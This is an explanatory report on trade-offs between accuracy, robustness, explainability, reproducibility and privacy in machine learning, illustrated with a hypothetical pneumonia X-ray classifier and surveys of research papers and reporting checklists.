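The derivation requires the shift to be unrelated to the features the classifiers rely on, and shortcuts violate this condition. One exception Miller and colleagues report is Camelyon17, the dataset closest to the pneumonia team's problem. It contains images of tissue from several hospitals, some of it with breast cancer. Among models with about 95% accuracy at the original hospitals, accuracy at a new hospital ranged from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95%.

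Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, looked at Camelyon17 more closely by retraining the last layer of ten pretrained networks. They used ten seeds for each network and stopped after one to ten passes through the data. They also trained a second set of last layers with a penalty that pushed them to rely on different features. In most of the ten networks, higher accuracy at the original hospitals went with lower accuracy at the new one beyond a certain point. The pattern was faint in the ordinary models but obvious in those trained with the penalty. Four of five other datasets also showed it to some extent.

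For example, suppose 80% of X-rays are clear-cut and a classifier labels all of them correctly. On the other 20%, it can either guess, and be right half the time, or follow a marker that is right 80% of the time at the training hospital and 30% elsewhere. Guessing gives an overall accuracy of 90% at any hospital, while following the marker gives 96% at the training hospital and 86% elsewhere. Selecting by accuracy at the training hospital would therefore favour the classifier that does worse elsewhere.

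Teney and colleagues say earlier studies missed such cases because those studies kept only fully trained models with the highest accuracy on familiar data. When they applied the same filter to their own results and pooled the ten networks, the inverse pattern disappeared. They say they cannot estimate how common the pattern is. The conflict may also be avoidable, since the best published methods for Camelyon17, which use extra knowledge about the task, beat Teney and colleagues' models on both measures.

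Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, show that wrong labels combined with many irrelevant features can be enough to reverse the usual relationship between accuracy on familiar data and accuracy on new data. This is a concern for medical datasets, where programs often extract the labels from radiologists' reports and can make mistakes. *Foundations of Multisensory Artificial Intelligence* (2024) reports that among models that combine several kinds of input, such as images and text, the more accurate ones tended to remain more accurate when the inputs were imperfect, but several of the best lost accuracy faster than the rest.

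Ordinary accuracy is therefore a reasonable guide to performance on new data that closely resemble the old, such as a rebuilt test set, but it is unsafe to rely on when a local cue may have changed. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) describes how to estimate accuracy on new data without new labels, using how often pairs of models agree. But models that share a shortcut will agree on the same wrong answers, so a hospital would still have to label a sample of its own X-rays.

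### Plotting the frontier

The pneumonia team can find out which kind of conflict it has in two steps. It first chooses the image alterations that matter and sets them at levels where radiologists can still make the diagnosis. It then trains a range of models and plots their scores.

The team then trains with TRADES at, say, six values of β, including zero, and with several seeds at each. It saves the model at several stages of training, because Teney and colleagues found that the best stage for familiar data often differs from the best stage for shifted data. The team measures each saved model's accuracy on three sets of validation images: unaltered X-rays from the home hospitals, altered ones, and X-rays from an outside hospital. It then averages each score over the seeds. The *frontier* consists of the models that no other model beats or equals on all three averages.

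To find the cause of a conflict, the team repeats the experiment with a quarter of the training images, with half of them, with a larger network and with a second training method.

| Result | Likely cause | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| The frontier keeps improving as the training set grows | Too little data | More X-rays, including unlabelled ones |
| Accuracy under attack is high on training images and low on validation images | Too little data, or a network that memorises | More X-rays, dropout |
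| Accuracy under attack is low even on training images | A weak method or too small a network | A larger network, another method |
| Accuracy rises at home and falls at the outside hospital | A local shortcut | X-rays from more hospitals, with pneumonia equally common at each |
| More data, a larger network and other methods all stop at the same frontier | Perhaps an unavoidable conflict | Choose a point on the frontier, or reconsider the limit |

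The last result is only indirect evidence of a conflict, because a better method may yet be found. The team can prove a conflict for individual images by finding pairs with different labels in which no pixel differs by more than 2ε. An attacker can alter both X-rays into the same halfway image, and the classifier can give that image only one label, so it must fail on at least one of the two. If 1,000 X-rays include 30 such pairs with no image in common, no classifier can exceed 97% accuracy under attack on that set. The team should check those 60 labels first, since most of the close pairs that Yang and colleagues found were duplicates with contradictory labels. Finding no pairs would not rule out a conflict, as the constructed task shows.

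After choosing a model from the frontier, the team measures all three scores again on X-rays it did not use to make the choice. For the third score, the X-rays come from a hospital whose data the team has not yet used.

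## When explanation or openness conflicts with the other goals

Much of the conflict between robustness and accuracy came from scarce data and weak training methods. Conflicts involving explanation or openness need the same scrutiny, because a team can avoid some by working differently but must choose between the goals in others.

### Explanation and accuracy

For tables of data, a model simple enough to follow is often as accurate as a more complex one, though many people assume otherwise. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (Rudin, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) compared seven methods for predicting loan default from 23 facts about people's credit history. The credit-scoring company FICO had supplied the data for a competition to explain black boxes. The competition's organisers thought that no model could be both accurate and interpretable.

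| Model | Accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 69.7% | 0.757 |
| Eight-layer neural network | 72.2% | 0.792 |
| Boosted trees (many small trees, each correcting the last) | 72.3% | 0.789 |
| Logistic regression | 73.1% | 0.801 |
| Two-layer additive risk model, interpretable | 73.8% | 0.806 |

Accuracy varied by about two points between test folds, so the table shows only that the interpretable model is no worse, not that it is better. A single decision tree with seven endpoints also reached about 72%.

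Other comparisons found that interpretable models performed only slightly worse. In *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026), a black box had an AUC of 0.917 and an additive model 0.900, so the black box ranked about 17 more positive-negative pairs correctly in every 1,000. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) cites work by Johansson and colleagues on 16 bio-pharmaceutical tasks, where opaque ensembles were more accurate than interpretable models, but by a limited margin. *XNNTab* (2025) describes an interpretable neural network for tabular data. The network beat other interpretable models on nearly all datasets and matched black boxes on some, but was slightly worse than boosted trees and random forests on one.

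These comparisons also depend on what counts as interpretable. Additive models that include pairs of features are usually classed as transparent because each pair has its own contour plot. In *BAM*, Koike (2026) objects that these plots can be too irregular to check against knowledge of the subject, and instead restricts each plot to a simple bell-shaped surface. On six datasets, the restricted model was about as accurate as ordinary additive models and slightly less accurate than the models with irregular plots.

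### Why a simple model may exist

The statistician Leo Breiman noticed that many different models often fit the same data about equally well. He called this the Rashomon effect, after a film in which four people give different accounts of the same crime. The *Rashomon set* contains every model f of a given kind whose error L is within a small margin θ of the best:

L(f) ≤ L(best) + θ.

Rudin and colleagues argue that a large Rashomon set probably contains a simple model. Suppose every complex model has a simple neighbour that gives a different answer for at most 1% of patients. Their accuracies then differ by at most one point. If the best network is 92% accurate and the set includes every model within two points of it, every network with at least 91% accuracy has a simple neighbour in the set. Two networks that differ on more than 2% of patients cannot share a neighbour, so a large and varied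 set contains many simple models, and a hospital can pick one that suits it.

In this example, the assumption about neighbours alone guarantees one good simple model, and a larger set only increases the number of such models. *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes* (Semenova, Rudin and Parr, 2019) states such conditions explicitly. Rudin and colleagues consider them reasonable for tabular data, since shallow decision trees can approximate deeper ones.

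The set of models with near-best accuracy is hard to measure, so Semenova and colleagues suggest an indirect sign of its size. If very different methods reach similar accuracy without overfitting, the set may be large and a simple model is worth searching for. The search can be very slow, because finding the best short rule list or small tree is computationally hard.

A simple model is more likely to match a complicated one's accuracy when the data are noisy. *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (2023) connects noisy data with large Rashomon sets, which are sets of models that perform about equally well. Rudin and colleagues explain that random outcomes make a model's measured error vary more from sample to sample, which makes overfitting easier. A team that notices the overfitting then moves to simpler models. Loan defaults and rearrests are partly unpredictable, and a complicated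 model cannot learn the unpredictable part any more than a simple one can.

The argument for simple models is much weaker for X-rays, because no short list of rules about single pixels performs nearly as well as a good network. If the nearest simple model disagreed with a 92% accurate network on 20% of patients, the simple model's accuracy could be as low as 72%. Rudin and colleagues themselves focus on noisy tabular data.

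For images, researchers make part of a network interpretable. *Interpretable Machine Learning* reports that networks that reason by comparing images with stored cases were as accurate as unrestricted ones. In *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020), Koh, Nguyen and colleagues trained networks to recognise named clinical findings on knee X-rays, such as bone spurs, and to grade the disease from those findings alone. Their accuracy was competitive with that of ordinary networks. Such a model shows how the grade follows from the findings, but not how the network recognised a bone spur. Somebody also has to label the findings for training.

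The case for interpretable models is weakest for text. A model that adds up weights for single words can sort messages by topic and remain interpretable, but nobody has a small, interpretable substitute for a large language model. Developers who need a large language model's abilities have to use post-hoc explanations, which have the weaknesses described earlier.

### Equal accuracy, different decisions

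A large Rashomon set also causes a problem, because its models can treat the same person differently. Suppose the pneumonia team trains two classifiers that are both 92% accurate, so each is wrong on 80 of 1,000 X-rays. Because there are only two possible labels, the classifiers disagree exactly when one is right and the other is wrong.

| Overlap between the errors | X-rays on which the classifiers disagree |
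|---|---|
| Both are wrong on the same 80 | 0 |
| The errors are independent | 2 × 0.92 × 0.08 × 1,000, or about 147 |
| They have no error in common | 80 + 80 = 160 |

The disagreement can therefore reach 16%, although the published accuracies are identical. In *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification*, Marx, du Pin Calmon and Ustun (2019) prove that the general limit is twice the best model's error rate plus the margin allowed to competing models. They call the largest disagreement between the best model and any single competing model *discrepancy*. *Ambiguity*, the share of people whose prediction would change under at least one competing model, can be much larger. Thirteen classifiers with 92% accuracy could together misclassify every one of the 1,000 patients at least once.

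Marx and colleagues used eight datasets about rearrest and missed court dates to measure how much predictions depend on the choice among similarly accurate models. They searched all linear classifiers whose error was within one percentage point of the best. Ambiguity, the share of people whose prediction would change under at least one of these classifiers, ranged from 4% to 53%. On the COMPAS rearrest data it was 44%, and switching to one particular alternative would have changed 17% of predictions. For violent rearrest, model choice could change the prediction for 72.9% of African-American defendants and 37.2% of white defendants.

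These rates come from models that are wrong about a third of the time, which leaves far more room for disagreement than an error rate of 8%. They are also worst cases found by a deliberate search. When the researchers instead varied the settings of logistic regression 1,100 times on the same COMPAS data, they found an ambiguity of 10% and a discrepancy of 7%, so a quick check can reveal the problem but cannot rule it out.

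Risk scores also vary across near-optimal models. *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* (2022) found that 35.3% of breast cancer risk estimates in one dataset changed by at least 20% across such models. The amount of variation depended on whether "near-optimal" referred to AUC or another measure.

### Equal accuracy, different reasons

Explanations can be even less reproducible than decisions. Rudin and colleagues measured how much four of their FICO models relied on three variables by scrambling each variable and recording the increase in the model's loss.

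| Model | External risk estimate | Recent credit inquiries | Share of credit limit in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees | 18% | 1% | 3% |
| Support vector machine | 15% | 1% | 12% |
| Logistic regression | 2% | 2% | 23% |
| Two-layer additive model | 1% | 8% | 0% |

All four models are 72% to 74% accurate. A second group could reproduce the accuracy of the boosted trees with logistic regression and still name a different variable as the most important. Each explanation may be faithful to its own model, but it is a mistake to treat either as a discovery about why people default. *Revisiting Rashomon* (2021) makes this point about scientific conclusions in general, and *Can we Agree?* (2023) applies it to post-hoc explanations.

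Fixing the random seed would make the explanation repeatable only by hiding the alternatives. *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* (2018) proposes studying a variable's importance across the whole class of good models. A report on the four FICO models would then give a range of 0% to 23% for the increase in loss from scrambling the share of credit in use. Breiman had suggested combining many good models into one, but there may be many equally good combinations.

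For individual decisions, Marx and colleagues want developers to report ambiguity and discrepancy as routinely as test error. They also suggest giving people the more favourable prediction when good models conflict, or not deploying a model. "Favourable" is harder to define in medicine than in lending, because a missed pneumonia and a needless treatment both do harm. The pneumonia team could send X-rays to a radiologist when the classifiers disagree. With two classifiers whose errors are independent, the radiologist would read about 15 extra X-rays per 100 patients, but the 0.6% of X-rays that both classifiers get wrong would still go undetected.

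### What happens when a team releases many models

A team that follows this advice may want to publish its whole Rashomon set. *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Hsu, Chen and colleagues, 2026; first released in November 2025) examines the consequences, mainly for small decision trees and similar models.

A single small decision tree reveals little about its training data. The proven limit on this information grows in proportion to the number of endpoints, so a tree with 70 endpoints has ten times the limit of one with 7. But simple models are easy to attack. If a rule list begins "under 40: low risk", an attacker can move any high-risk person into the low-risk group by falsifying one answer.

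An owner who has a Rashomon set can respond to an attack by switching to another accurate model from the set. Hsu and colleagues call this *reactive robustness*. It works only if the replacement behaves differently on the attacked cases, because the accuracy of two models can differ by no more than the share of cases on which they disagree. If an attack cuts a model's accuracy to 20%, a replacement that gives the same answers on 90% of the attacked cases cannot exceed 30%. In experiments with attacks on the best tree, the trees that differed most from it tended to withstand the attack best.

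This is a weaker property than worst-case robustness. An attacker who has the published set can look for a change that fools several models at once. Hsu and colleagues tested such attacks on trees and found that switching still helped. They argue that joint attacks take a lot of computation and are sometimes impossible, but the computation needed may fall.

Publishing more models also reveals more about the training data. The researchers trained trees on 100 cases, released up to 200 of the trees one after another, and used a program to try to reconstruct the data. The reconstruction was more accurate when the released trees differed more from one another, so the variety that blocks an attack also helps someone recover the data.

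The danger to an individual depends on the size of the dataset. Hsu and colleagues prove that every model stays in the set when one of n records is replaced, provided the margin widens by 2/n. That is two percentage points for 100 records but only 0.002 points for 100,000, so a set trained on many patients barely depends on any one of them. The reconstruction experiment used too few cases to show much about the risk at a hospital with 20,000 X-rays. Their recommendation to keep a varied set inside the organisation and publish a few representative models is still sensible. An outside auditor could examine the rest under supervision.

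### Readable maps from robust models

Small rule lists are readable but fragile, whereas in image networks robustness and readability often go together. Tsipras and colleagues plotted the gradient for each pixel. The plots looked like noise for ordinary networks, but for adversarially trained networks they followed the edges and shapes that people notice.

Etmann, Lunz and colleagues (2019), in *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability*, explain part of this with a linear model. If the model classifies an image x by the sign of w·x, the smallest change that reverses its answer has the length

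|w·x| / ‖w‖ = ‖x‖ × |cosine of the angle between w and x|.

The gradient map of this model is w itself, so for a given image, the model that is hardest to attack is the one whose map looks most like the image. Their experiments with neural networks showed a similar tendency, though the networks' non-linear behaviour weakened it.

A more readable saliency map is not necessarily more faithful to the model. The gradient describes exactly how the output responds to tiny changes in the input, whether the plot looks like a lung or like static. Adversarial training changes the model, so the clearer map describes a model that depends on broader features. If the strongest feature is a marker in the corner of the image, the map may show it very clearly. That would help a developer find the fault, but it would falsely reassure a doctor who judged the map by its sharpness.

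The team therefore still needs the faithfulness tests described earlier. It also cannot train a robust copy of its classifier and use the copy's clear maps to explain the original, because the two models may rely on different features. To get the clearer maps, it has to deploy the robust model and accept any loss of accuracy.

### Fixed conditions and general results

Semmelrock and colleagues found a tension between reproducibility and generalisability in Gundersen's scale of sharing. The same tension arises within a single study when a team fixes the scanner, the cropping and the software to keep its results consistent.

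Suppose the new pneumonia classifier beats the old one by 2 points on average, but the lead varies between setups with a standard deviation of 2 points. Single runs within a setup also vary, with a standard deviation of 1.41 points. The team can run each model 20 times.

| Design | Standard error within the chosen setup | Standard error as an estimate for setups in general |
|---|---|---|
| 20 runs in one setup | 0.32 | √(2² + 1.41²/20), or 2.02 |
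| 4 runs in each of 5 setups | 0.71 in each | √(2²/5 + 1.41²/20), or 0.95 |

A team that happens to choose a setup with a 4-point lead will get nearly the same result every time. Another team may find no lead in its setup, and both can be right. Spreading the runs over five setups makes each local result less precise but more than halves the error of the general estimate.

The team can vary the conditions on purpose and keep the work reproducible by recording them and sharing the code and seed for every run. Others can then repeat any run exactly and see how far the result depends on the setup. The main limit is the budget, since variation needs more scanners, hospitals or computing time. A team that can afford only one setup can still make an honest claim about that setup, but many claim more than that. Semmelrock and colleagues cite a review of biomedical studies in which only about 15%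 of recommendations to use a model in clinics or on other populations had supporting validation.

### When sharing can do harm

Research is easiest to reproduce when everything is public, but X-rays belong to patients who may not have agreed to publication. Semmelrock and colleagues cite a review in which only 16 of 257 papers on radiomics, the statistical analysis of medical images, shared their data or used public datasets. Privacy may be one reason, and a lack of incentives another.

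Removing names is not enough to prevent identification. *Causality Is Key to Understand and Balance Multiple Goals in Trustworthy ML* (Binkyte, Sheth and colleagues, 2025) cites evidence that people can be identified from indirect details. A leaky model can recognise a patient by their pacemaker or ribcage, and someone with another X-ray of that patient could use the same features to find them in a public collection.

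Sharing a trained model without its training data reduces the privacy risk but does not remove it. In 2021 Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues generated text with GPT-2, an OpenAI language model, and recovered more than 600 passages memorised from its training data, some of which contained names and contact details.

*Differential privacy* limits such leaks by adding random noise during training. For any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one person's record, it requires

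P(training on D gives a result in S) ≤ e^ε × P(training on D′ gives a result in S)

for every set S of possible results. A smaller ε means stronger privacy and usually more noise. The noise does most damage to small groups. An error of five cases changes a count of 10,000 by 0.05% and a count of 100 by 5%. Binkyte and colleagues cite work in which private training reduced accuracy more for underrepresented groups, so a hospital should check those groups separately.

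Teams can also control who sees what.

| Arrangement | What outsiders can check | What remains unsolved |
|---|---|---|
| Secure data environment, where approved researchers run their code on the hospital's computers | The score, the data split and new analyses | Approval is slow, the hospital may refuse critics, and exported models can leak data |
| Synthetic data, which a program generates to resemble the originals | Whether the code runs and follows the described steps | The score may differ, rare diseases may vanish, and the program may copy real patients |
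| Staged access, where a few vetted testers get the model before others | Performance and dangerous behaviour | The owner chooses its own examiners, and later versions may behave differently |

The secure environment comes closest to full openness because outsiders can inspect the real images for duplicates and markers. Synthetic data is useful for preparing code before a visit, but it cannot replace that inspection because the generator may remove the fault an inspector needs to find. The pneumonia team could publish its code and a synthetic sample, and let independent researchers check the score inside the hospital.

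Staged access matters most when the danger comes from what a model can do. If a model could help someone break into computers or make a weapon, publishing its parameters would let others remove its safeguards, and the developer could not recall the copies. OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages in 2019, with the smallest version in February and the largest in November. Such a delay gives testers time to look for misuse, but the final release still can't be undone. If the danger is severe, a developer could leave a frozen copy with an independent body that reruns disputed tests. This would make the research less reproducible, because other researchers would have to trust that body. A pneumonia classifier poses no comparable danger, so this argument does not justify keeping its code secret.

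### Whether causal models remove the conflicts

*Trustworthy AI Suffers from Invariance Conflicts and Causality is the Solution* (Binkyte, Sheth et al., 2026), an ICML position paper, offers one explanation for many of these conflicts. It describes each goal as a requirement that a model's behaviour stay the same under certain changes. Robustness requires stability when the environment changes, privacy when one person's record enters or leaves the training data, and fairness when a protected attribute such as race changes. Explainability requires a model to ignore irrelevant changes and respond predictably to relevant ones. But a model can improve its ordinary accuracy by using any correlation in the data, including those that the other goals require it to ignore.

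A causal graph, a diagram whose arrows show what influences what, lets a team block one route of influence and leave another open. In one simulation, a model predicts whether patients will return to hospital within 30 days. Age affects laboratory results, which is a legitimate reason for a different prediction. Age also affects the type of insurance, which counts as an unfair reason in the simulation. Each hospital leaves its own artefacts in the images, and these artefacts do not influence readmission. A general fairness penalty weakens the legitimate route along with the unfair one, whereas the causal model drops age, insurance and artefacts, and keeps the laboratory results and the hospital.

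The causal model scored best of five methods on accuracy, fairness, privacy and explainability. At an unfamiliar hospital, however, it did worse than a method that used less causal knowledge but was trained on data from six hospital environments.

The simulation illustrates the idea but is weak evidence for it, as the researchers largely acknowledge. They wrote the equations and gave the causal model the correct graph. Their explainability score measures reliance on the features they had declared legitimate, so any model that uses only those features gets full marks. Fairness and privacy both depended on insurance in this example, so removing that variable improved both. Only the causal model received the hospital as a direct input, which may have helped its accuracy.

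The account fits shortcuts well. If a graph marks the letter in the corner as an effect of the hospital, the team knows to ignore it, but someone must first notice the letter. The team must also be careful when applying the rule that a target's causes remain reliable predictors. Pneumonia causes the shadow on an X-ray, so a team that kept only the causes of pneumonia would discard the shadow. It has to find the effects of the disease that look the same everywhere instead. Methods that try to learn these effects from data need enough variety in the data. The position paper cites a proof by Rosenfeld and colleagues that one such method fails with too few training environments, and the pneumonia team has data from only two hospitals.

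Causal knowledge would not remove every conflict between robustness and accuracy either. In the task constructed to prove the robustness theorem, the weak features genuinely predict the label, but an attacker can still reverse them.

Explanation and accuracy conflict for a different reason, which is that people can follow only so many steps. A network could respond to all the right causes and still be too large for a person to follow. A graph could help choose among equally accurate models by ruling out those that use the marker, but several may remain that differ in their decisions and the reasons for them. Reproducibility is not among the paper's goals. The tension between fixed conditions and general results comes mostly from limited budgets.

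Causal models might make some releases safer. Binkyte and colleagues cite work by Tople and colleagues showing that such models resisted attempts to find out who was in the training data and needed less noise for comparable privacy. But a causal graph cannot determine who may see a patient's X-ray or whether a dangerous model should be public. Binkyte and colleagues accept that some tensions will remain and that some are disagreements about values.

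## Deciding what to require and reporting it

Few teams can run every test described so far, and some of the goals conflict. What a team can leave out depends on how other people will use the result. A researcher who tries the pneumonia team's idea on other images loses a few weeks if it fails, but a patient whom the classifier wrongly clears may go untreated.

### Requirements by use

| Use of the result | Indispensable | Can be relaxed | Cost of relaxing it |
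|---|---|---|---|
| Exploratory paper | Reproducibility | Generalisability, robustness, explainability | The claim covers only the data tested, and some promising ideas will turn out to be luck |
| Scientific claim built on a model | Reproducibility, and generalisability to the population in the claim | Robustness to attack; explainability, unless the claim is about which variables matter | The finding is no evidence that the model is safe to use |
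| System that affects people | Generalisability to the place of use, and robustness to changes expected there | Public reproducibility, if independent testers can examine the system; explainability for some tasks | Testers can measure a failure but may not find its cause |

Separate test data is a precondition for all three uses, because a score inflated by leakage supports none of them.

Readers of an exploratory paper have to decide whether to spend time on its idea. If the pneumonia team reports that a new way of cropping X-rays seems to help, readers need the code, the data split and the number of variants the team tried. The team can leave testing at the outside hospital for later, provided it claims nothing beyond its own images.

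A paper makes a scientific claim when it uses a model as evidence about the world, for example to argue that chest X-rays show early signs of severe pneumonia. The patients in the data must then represent the population the claim is about. If the paper also identifies the signs, it needs explanations from more than one model, since equally accurate models can rely on different features.

For a system that affects people, evidence from where it will be used matters most. A company may keep its training code private if independent testers can run the model on their own patients. Whether users need explanations depends on the task. A radiologist can see without an explanation whether a program has outlined the lungs correctly, but someone refused a loan can hardly contest the decision without knowing the reasons. Oneto and Chicco advise teams to put patients first when the people involved want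 different things, and to document and justify each trade-off.

### Checklists for research papers

REFORMS is a checklist for scientific claims that rest on a model's performance. Nineteen researchers from computer science, mathematics, the social sciences and biomedicine developed it (Kapoor, Cantrell and colleagues, 2023). They drew on three existing checklists, discussed a draft online and removed items that would apply to few studies. The final checklist has 32 items in eight groups, from the goals of the study to its limits.

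Authors must name the population their claim is about and justify why their data represent it. Three items deal with leakage. Authors must show that they prepared the data and built the model using only the training set, explain how they handled duplicates and related cases, and justify every input. If answered honestly, the first of these would have exposed the faulty imputation in the civil-war papers, and the third would have exposed the variables that recorded civil wars. The most demanding item is a script that reproduces every result in the paper. Kapoor and colleagues accept that this is not always possible, and let authors and referees decide which items are relevant. This makes the list usable in many fields, but an author can also dismiss an awkward item as irrelevant.

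They exclude research on new methods, as well as prediction inside a company, such as guessing who will click on an advertisement. They argue that a company can often check whether its predictions come true, and that this is a better test than a checklist. This check works less well for a sepsis alert than for advertisements, because treatment can prevent the event the model predicted.

TRIPOD+AI is a reporting checklist for medical prediction models, whether they use regression or machine learning. In *TRIPOD+AI statement*, Collins, Moons and colleagues (2024) updated a 2015 checklist. They began with 65 candidate items and surveyed experts twice, with 170 respondents in the first round and 200 in the second. An item normally needed 70% of respondents to rate it desirable or essential. One on involving patients and the public got 69%, but the steering group kept it for discussion, and it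 is in the final list. Twenty-eight people then met online and settled 17 items that were new, reworded or not yet agreed.

The final checklist has 27 items, divided into 52 parts. Authors have to justify the number of patients, explain how they handled missing data and report performance with confidence intervals, including for important subgroups. They also have to describe the model fully enough for others to run it on new patients, and state any restrictions on access.

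*The TRIPOD-LLM reporting guideline for studies using large language models* (Gallifant, Afshar and colleagues, 2025) extended the list to large language models, which Collins and colleagues did not consider. It has 19 main items and 50 subitems. Of these, 14 main items and 32 subitems apply to every study, and the rest depend on the design and task. According to *Reporting Gaps and Challenges in Randomized Trials of Generative AI*, authors have to give the model's name, version, training date, architecture and any fine-tuning. Another research group needs these details to tell whether it is testing the same model.

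### FUTURE-AI

*Artificial Intelligence Reporting Guidelines in Dentomaxillofacial Radiology* notes that FUTURE-AI is a set of principles for building, testing and using medical AI, not a reporting guideline. In *FUTURE-AI* (2023), Lekadir, Feragen and colleagues describe how 117 experts from 50 countries agreed on the principles over two years. Small working groups drafted 55 recommendations, and seven rounds of comment, voting and discussion turned these into 30. *FUTURE-AI* (2025), the version in the medical journal *BMJ*, groups the recommendations under fairness, universality (which is similar to generalisability), traceability, usability, robustness and explainability.

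Fewer than 5% of members disagreed with any recommendation in the final vote, partly because the group had already dropped or reworded the disputed ones. One would have required systematic tests against adversarial attacks, which many members saw as a matter for cybersecurity. Another would have required third parties to run clinical evaluations, which members considered impractical on a large scale, especially where resources are limited. That objection is reasonable, but outside evaluation can reveal a great deal, as it did with the sepsis model.

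The experts rated 13 of the 30 practices "highly recommended" for research and 26 for deployment in tools meant for patients. The practices added for deployment include local testing, logging, regular audits and evidence that the tool helps patients. Testing on external data and testing robustness are highly recommended even for research, which is stricter than the table above. Requiring both of every exploratory paper would stop some small teams from publishing early ideas, and narrowing a paper's claims also protects readers but takes less work.

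The experts seem too lenient on explainability. They highly recommend asking users whether they need explanations, and cite diagnosis as a case where explanations are critical. Yet they rate testing the explanations as only "recommended", even for deployed tools. A hospital could therefore follow every highly recommended practice and still show doctors saliency maps that nobody had tested.

### Duties under the EU AI Act

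The European Union's AI Act of 2024 makes some of these requirements law for systems it classes as high-risk. A medical tool is high-risk mainly when it is part of a medical device that an outside body must assess, as a pneumonia classifier normally would be. Lekadir and colleagues write that all AI tools in healthcare are high-risk, which is too broad. The Act exempts systems built solely for scientific research.

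Article 13 requires developers to make a high-risk system transparent enough for its users to interpret the output and use it appropriately. The instructions must state the system's purpose, its tested accuracy and robustness, and known circumstances that could affect them. Where applicable, they must also describe any features that help explain the output.

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout a system's life. Developers must make the system as resilient as possible to errors and faults and, where appropriate, protect it against manipulated training data and adversarial examples. The Act sets no minimum accuracy, so technical standards and the bodies that assess each product largely determine what level is appropriate.

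These duties were due to apply from August 2026 to listed uses such as credit scoring, and from August 2027 to AI in products already under EU safety law, such as medical devices. An amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026).

| | Reproducibility | Generalisability | Robustness to altered inputs | Explainability |
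|---|---|---|---|---|
| REFORMS | Data, code, computing environment, instructions, script | Evidence of external validity, and contexts where the findings may not hold | No item | No item |
| TRIPOD+AI | Protocol, availability of data and code, full model | Differences between development and test data | Only how to handle poor or missing inputs in use | No item |
| FUTURE-AI | Technical documentation, but no recommendation to share code or data | External data or several sites, then a local test | List the expected variations, train on representative data, test | Ask users whether they need it, then test it |
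| AI Act, Articles 13 and 15 | No duty to let other researchers repeat the work | Accuracy appropriate to the stated purpose | Resilience to faults, protection against attacks | Output that users can interpret |

Neither research checklist includes a test that would reveal that a classifier is reading the markers on an X-ray, so a team could complete both and miss the fault. To cover all four demands, a team therefore has to combine a research checklist with the tests in FUTURE-AI.

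### Whether authors comply

In *Machine learning-based COVID-19 prognostic models lag behind in reporting quality*, Partheniadis, Talimtzi and colleagues (2026) checked 53 studies that predicted how COVID-19 patients would fare. All had tested a model on external data, so they were probably better than average. Even so, reports of conventional models met only 38.1% of the applicable items in the 2015 TRIPOD checklist, and reports of machine learning models met 28.4% of those in TRIPOD+AI. No study fully reported a sample size calculation. Sixteen reported following TRIPOD, and seven attached a completed checklist.

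The comparison between the two groups is weak. All 53 studies date from 2020 to 2023, and TRIPOD+AI appeared in April 2024, so the lower figure shows how many later requirements the studies happened to meet. The groups were also scored against different checklists, and an item scored zero if any part of it was missing. The result for conventional models is more informative, since their checklist had existed for at least five years. Journals had done little to promote it, and only four of the 53 studies appeared in a journal that recommended TRIPOD.

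Studies of language models omit information that is easy to supply. *Multiturn Large Language Model–Based Conversational Agents for Patients With Cancer and Caregivers* covers eight studies. None of them gave its prompts in full, and three gave no information about their prompts. *Clinical applications and limitations of large language models in nephrology* applied TRIPOD-LLM to research on kidney disease and found that studies often left out prompting strategies and seldom shared code.

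### Whether complete reports mean good research

A common criticism of checklists is that they reward complete reporting rather than good research. Authors can satisfy several items of TRIPOD+AI by stating that they prepared no protocol, did not register the study and did not involve patients in designing or running it. A paper that does this could still score full marks. These answers are useful because they tell readers what is missing, but the score does not measure the quality of the study. Collins and colleagues warn that their checklist is "not a quality appraisal tool" and refer readers to PROBAST to assess the risk of bias.

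The COVID-19 review by Roberts and colleagues shows that good reporting does not guarantee quality. The reviewers saw no potential clinical use even in the papers that had passed their documentation check.

Some statements on a form are also untrue. Kapoor and colleagues cite a study by Gabelica and colleagues of 1,792 papers whose authors had promised to share data on request. For 1,669 of these papers (93%), the authors did not share the data. A checklist that accepts "available on request" therefore mostly records an intention to share data.

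The remedy is for somebody to check, which takes time. When Liu and Salganik edited a special issue of a sociology journal, they tried to rerun the code for all 12 papers. After 13 months and dozens of emails, they had verified seven. Few journals could do this for every paper, but an editor could require a check when a paper's main claim depends on a computed result that nobody else can easily verify. The evidence that conference checklists alone improve documentation is mixed.

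### A reviewer's appraisal of the pneumonia classifier

Suppose the pneumonia team submits its paper, which claims that the classifier detects pneumonia more accurately than the older model (92% against 90%) and that hospitals can use it to support diagnosis. A reviewer may ask for another 100 training runs and 2,000 newly labelled images. The outcomes below are invented.

The reviewer begins with checks that use none of this budget. The shared list of patients shows that nine people appear in both the training and test sets. Without their X-rays, the score falls from 92.0% to 91.9%. The team has to correct the figure, but the leak does not explain the result.

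| Check | Training runs | New labels |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated runs | 80: for each model, 20 to tune it and 20 with different seeds | 600 X-rays from the following year at the two home hospitals |
| Outside hospital | None | 1,200 X-rays |
| Corruption tests | None | 200 noisy X-rays, to see whether a radiologist can still make the diagnosis |
| Explanation checks | 20: 10 with a planted marker and 10 with the existing markers covered | None |

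The outside-hospital test and the corruption tests need no training runs because they use the finished classifier. The outside-hospital test gets most of the labels because pneumonia is rarer there. If 10% of the hospital's patients have the disease, 1,200 X-rays will include about 120 cases, enough to estimate a detection rate near 90% to within 5 or 6 percentage points. For an exploratory paper on a training method, the reviewer would drop the outside-hospital test and use those labels to compare the two models.

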